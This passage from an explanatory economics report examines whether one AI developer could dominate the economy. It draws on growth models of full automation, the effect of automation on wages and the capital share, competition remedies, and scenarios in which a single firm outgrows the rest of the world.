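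Past ratios may also be a poor guide to automated research. Large AI systems may coordinate better than thousands of separate people, which would raise λ. But some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers are available. If this limits every developer to the same maximum speed, extra compute stops helping and a lead stops widening. Trammell and Korinek also suggest AI may need new data from real work. A developer with many customers would then have an advantage that compute alone could not replace.

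AI was already contributing to developers' research when Korinek and Vipra described the loop. Google had just announced that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. That figure covers all of the company's code, not just its AI research, so it doesn't measure how much AI sped up the research or how much harder the next advance would be. The OECD's 2026 brief lists self-improving models among the forces that could strengthen an early lead.

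A rival can use the leader's released model in its own research if the terms of sale allow it, which narrows the gap in research tools. The loop therefore favours the leader most when the leader keeps a better model for itself. The leader can also choose which outsiders get early access. Korinek and Vipra point out that OpenAI offered GPT-4 early to a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, which gave them an advantage over their competitors. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

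A developer that holds a model back gives up sales that could pay for more compute. Leaks, departing staff and imitation also spread what the leader has learned, and the two-firm calculation leaves out all of these. If rivals can copy most of the lead within six months, it may not last long enough to multiply over several years as it does in the equation.

### Remedies and their costs

Korinek and Vipra propose remedies for each source of dominance. To weaken data feedback loops, governments could create public training datasets or require companies to share data in some cases. Sharing can conflict with privacy law. Hagiu and Wright also point out that firms that expect to share their data have less reason to offer customers low prices to collect it. Customers may therefore be worse off at first, even if sharing later helps a weaker rival.

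Making it easier to switch between models would help counter customer inertia. Common technical standards would let a business replace one model with another without rewriting its software. Services that offer several developers' models for one flat fee would help individuals try alternatives. Neither measure would transfer the information an assistant has built up about its user, so people would also need a way to take that information with them.

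Korinek and Vipra suggest slowing the intelligence feedback loop by having developers disclose research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. They also favour public research and open-source development. In the two-firm illustration, these policies raise the follower's A directly, so they work whether λ/β is above or below 1. But if rivals can use every discovery immediately, a developer has less reason to pay for the research.

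To address vertical integration, regulators need to control mergers and partnerships more closely. Korinek and Vipra want authorities to have stronger powers to block harmful acquisitions in advance, since a buyer can absorb a startup's secrets before a court undoes the deal. They also want authorities to examine exclusive cloud contracts and hiring deals that resemble takeovers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already restricts how large platforms treat rivals, but a company normally has to meet its criteria for three years before the rules apply, while the best AI model may change within months.

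If one developer became essential anyway, non-discrimination rules could require it to offer similar customers the same terms, as electricity companies do in the United States. The rules would stop it from cutting off a competitor, but it could still charge everyone too much. Athey and Scott Morton show that prices are difficult to control when a monopolist charges both for access and for each use, because it can raise one fee if a regulator caps the other. They conclude that regulating both fees, along with policies to help displaced workers, can raise national welfare.

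Some of these remedies could make AI less safe. Developers in close competition may cut back on safety research to release a model sooner. Forced disclosure and open release can also spread dangerous capabilities, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Korinek and Vipra write that governments may have to give up some competition if AI comes to pose serious risks.

Others dispute that openness and safety conflict. In Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*, Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, argues that openness is one of the most important routes to safety and security. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that strict safety rules could also protect leading AI firms from competition, just as Europe's privacy regulation increased concentration among web service providers.

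Developers might also want to slow down together for safety, which raises a problem for competition policy. An agreement to delay better models could harm customers much as an agreement to restrict output would. But without some coordination, a developer that slows down risks losing customers to one that does not.

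## What the growth models say about who gains

A developer that no rival could catch would dominate the economy only if AI did most of the work. Economists study that situation with growth models, which track how income divides between workers and the owners of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). One firm could dominate only if capital earned a large income, but that income could go to one company or to millions of shareholders.

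### When machines can build machines

Today, machines and workers mostly complement each other. A second excavator adds little without a second driver, so as capital accumulates, labour becomes the bottleneck and wages rise. AI could turn machines and workers into gross substitutes, meaning that their elasticity of substitution (how easily firms can swap one for the other) is above one. Output could then keep growing even if only the more plentiful of the two increased.

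Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case, in which machines can do everything that workers do:

Y = AK + BL.

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A is the output per unit of capital, and B is the output per unit of labour. In this model, machines can make more machines without workers, so A also measures how many machines one machine can build in a year. Capital then grows exponentially as long as its owners reinvest enough to outpace wear and tear, even with no new workers or technology. If A also keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

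The labour share is BL/(AK + BL), which falls towards zero as K grows. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 at the start, owners of capital earn $40, and the capital stock doubles every five years. After 20 years, workers still earn $60 but owners of capital earn $640, so the labour share has fallen from 60 percent to less than 9 percent.

Wages stay flat in this example because machines replace workers perfectly. If the elasticity of substitution were 2, wages would grow half as fast as output, so workers would get richer even as their share of income fell towards zero. But wages can fall if better robots draw investment away from the equipment that people work with. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, people and equipment work together in one sector and robots work alone in another. If equipment earns a third of the income in the first sector, wages rise only if technology there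 improves more than half as fast as the robots.

A common objection is that land, minerals and energy would stop such growth. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource that always earns the same share of income, and find that long-run growth is

g = g_A/(1 − capital share),

where g_A is the rate of technological progress. Suppose better technology adds 1 percent to output each year. Capital grows in line with output, and the extra capital raises output further, which pays for still more capital. With a capital share of 33 percent, these rounds add up to growth of 1.5 percent a year. With a share of 95 percent, they add up to 20 percent, more than 13 times as fast. Trammell and Korinek use 95 percent because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, and full automation would leave almost all the rest to capital.

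They do not estimate how likely any of this is. They found little sign of it in data up to 2025, since machines and workers still complemented each other and growth was not speeding up.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh model the path to full automation. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, the frontier, and only people can do the rest. The frontier advances exponentially, much as computing power has. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

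As the frontier advances, the existing capital has to cover more tasks, while people crowd into the fewer tasks that remain. Labour stops being scarce once an automated task has no more capital than a remaining task has labour. If Φ is the automated share of tasks, this happens when K/Φ = L/(1 − Φ), or

Φ = K/(K + L).

Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital, one unit of labour and 61 percent of tasks automated. A unit of labour then earns 8.8 times as much as a unit of capital, and workers receive 66 percent of income. If capital stayed fixed, labour would stop being scarce at 82 percent automation. By that point, output would have risen by 31 percent, but wages would have fallen by 64 percent, and workers would receive 18 percent of income.

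Investment raises the threshold. If the capital stock doubled, labour would remain scarce until 90 percent of tasks were automated. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages collapse. Below that rate wages keep growing, and they grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent a year.

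| Scenario | Automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages rise with it |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
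| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of harder ones | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, summarizes the two AGI scenarios as output rising more than tenfold while wages collapse. The 18 percent growth rate follows from the chosen parameters and is not a forecast. After full automation, capital yields 50 percent a year in the model. Subtracting 10 points for wear and tear and 4 for people's impatience to consume leaves 36, and people's preference for steady consumption halves that to 18. The Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* uses models of this kind as a benchmark for its most extreme scenario, which is well beyond mainstream estimates of AI's effect on growth.

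A scarce resource worsens the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh add one that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even at the business-as-usual pace of automation, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. The resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation. Growth also stalls, unlike in Trammell and Korinek's formula, because technology does not otherwise improve in this version of the model. In another version, without the scarce resource, AI also automates research, and both output and wages grow rapidly.

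### Who earns the returns on compute

Korinek and Suh's basic model assumes that capital can move freely from one task to another, but in practice a truck cannot do the work of an AI chip. They therefore also consider what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks before anyone has built the compute to run it.

The first unit of compute replaces a unit of labour and earns the same as that labour. At the model's starting values, this is 8.8 times the return on ordinary capital. As firms build more compute, wages and the return on compute fall together until no people are left in the newly automated tasks. After that, wages recover, while the return on compute keeps falling until it matches the return on ordinary capital. Korinek and Suh warn that this adjustment may take a long time.

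Profits could therefore be very high during an AI boom and ordinary later. The boom profits may also go to chipmakers instead of AI developers. Profits will stay high only if something stops other firms from building more compute.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a different model with competitive markets. Once compute can do all the work that growth requires, a worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same work with compute. Total compute keeps growing, so the labour share falls towards zero and almost all income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo, who like Korinek sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, leaves open who those owners should be. The same growth path could occur with one company owning the compute, or with compute treated as a public resource, like land, and its returns shared among all citizens.

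Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, but the two comparisons have different starting points. Restrepo's starts from an economy where people work without compute or other capital. Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of capital that complements their work, and they lose that advantage as automation spreads that capital across more tasks. After the collapse, they earn what they would have earned with no capital.

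### From capital's share to one firm's share

Korinek and Suh's model has one representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, it gains more from its capital than it loses in wages. The representative firm takes prices as given and pays out all its revenue as wages and returns to capital, so it makes no profit beyond the ordinary return. A shift of income from labour to capital in this model is therefore not evidence that any company has gained power.

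A shift of income from labour to capital would not by itself make a company dominant. If a company owns 2 percent of all capital, and capital earns a third of national income, the company's capital earns about 0.7 percent of national income. If full automation cut the labour share to zero and the company still owned 2 percent of capital, its capital would earn 2 percent of national income. Its share of income would triple, but the shares of other capital owners would triple as well.

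Some of the models Trammell and Korinek review do include monopoly, through what economists call creative destruction. An innovator earns extra profit only until someone else finds a better process. Faster research shortens that period, so the innovator has less time to recover its costs, as does the developer of an AI model that is quickly imitated.

Firms would then invest less in research until innovations came slowly enough to pay for themselves, so automating research might not raise growth. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which automating research lowers growth, because AI speeds up one of two stages of research and so shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other.

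In these models, one firm often has a monopoly, but another firm soon replaces it. This turnover depends on someone other than the leader making the next innovation. A leader that kept replacing its own products could keep its monopoly, and the intelligence feedback loop might let it do this.

A high capital share leads to a dominant firm only if ownership is concentrated, markups last, or one firm outgrows all the others.

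**Concentrated ownership.** In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation would make the ownership of capital ever more unequal unless governments taxed it heavily. Rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by 2025. At present, accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, which limits inequality, but this effect would disappear after full automation. If two investors started with equal fortunes and reinvested everything, one earning 10 percent a year would have four times as much after 50 years as one earning 7 percent.

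Trammell and Patel's forecast rests on several assumptions. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht lists some of the issues involved, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays taxes. Even if the forecast is right, it is about rich people, who can spread their wealth over thousands of competing firms. To dominate through ownership, one company would have to own much of the world's factories, robots and energy supply as well as its AI.

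**Lasting markups.** A firm can also take a large share of income by keeping its prices well above its costs, but only if customers spend a great deal on what it sells. If AI services made up 40 percent of world output and one firm sold all of them at a 30 percent profit margin, its profits would be 12 percent of world output.

Competition limits the markup to the leader's advantage over the next best model. Suppose the leading model costs $5 million a year to run and would raise a factory's yearly profit, before AI costs, by $50 million. A lone supplier could charge almost $50 million. But if a rival offers a model that costs the same to run and raises profit by $40 million, competition can push the rival's price down to $5 million. The leader can then charge at most about $15 million, and the factory keeps $35 million of the gain.

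Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the same point about trade. In one scenario, American AI systems direct workers in German factories to build advanced robots. A single American AI company might take most of the gains, but if several compete, most might go to the German companies that supply the factories and machines.

### Could one firm outgrow the rest?

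Suppose a firm produces 1 percent of world output and grows by 40 percent a year, while the rest of the world economy grows by 10 percent. Each year, its output relative to the rest of the world's grows by a factor of 1.4/1.1, or about 1.27. After about 19 years, it produces half of world output. If its faster growth lasted only five years, it would produce about 3 percent.

Automation alone doesn't let one firm pull ahead of the others. In the Y = AK + BL economy, owners who earn the same return and reinvest the same fraction of their income grow their capital at the same rate, so their shares of the total stay the same. A firm pulls ahead only if, for a long time, it earns a higher return, reinvests a larger fraction of its income or attracts more outside money.

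Davidson describes how a gap could arise if growth keeps speeding up after AGI, though the essay notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. In the essay's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If two economies that do not trade start with outputs of 60 and 40, the smaller one reaches 60 by the time the larger one has doubled to 120, and only 100 by the time the larger one reaches 600.

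Trade changes who benefits from size, because economies that trade freely grow more like a single unit. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest by cutting itself off, since the other three quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster. It would first need more than half of world output. A company that starts with 1 percent is much further from that threshold.

In a brief appendix on companies, Davidson sketches a possible route to dominance. A developer first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else. It must then acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world combined before rivals catch up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far too much for the company to buy. But if it began with $1 trillion and its machines doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion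 after nine months.

Davidson's own estimate is that, soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. The essay calls the outcome plausible but unlikely, both because of this growth rate and because governments would have strong reasons to intervene. In a later note, Davidson raised the odds, reasoning that the company would probably make its attempt with AI well beyond AGI, which could build machines faster.

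Rivals could also copy the leader's technology. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that copying would be too slow. If superhuman AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, human engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, possibly bought from the leader's competitors. Both agreed that a six-month lead could matter much more when progress is that fast. So a lead that gives a firm little power over its customers today could become decisive if AI research speeds up enough and rivals cannot buy comparable models.

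The leader would also need other companies' help. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and has no close competitor. Davidson argued that ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any joint work, or wait six months and deal with the second-best developer instead. The commenter thought an AI company that far ahead could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to help build rival machines. Davidson conceded that ASML is one of the hardest cases for the AI company, since most other suppliers have more competitors and so less bargaining power. Governments could still tax whatever the AI company produced on their territory.
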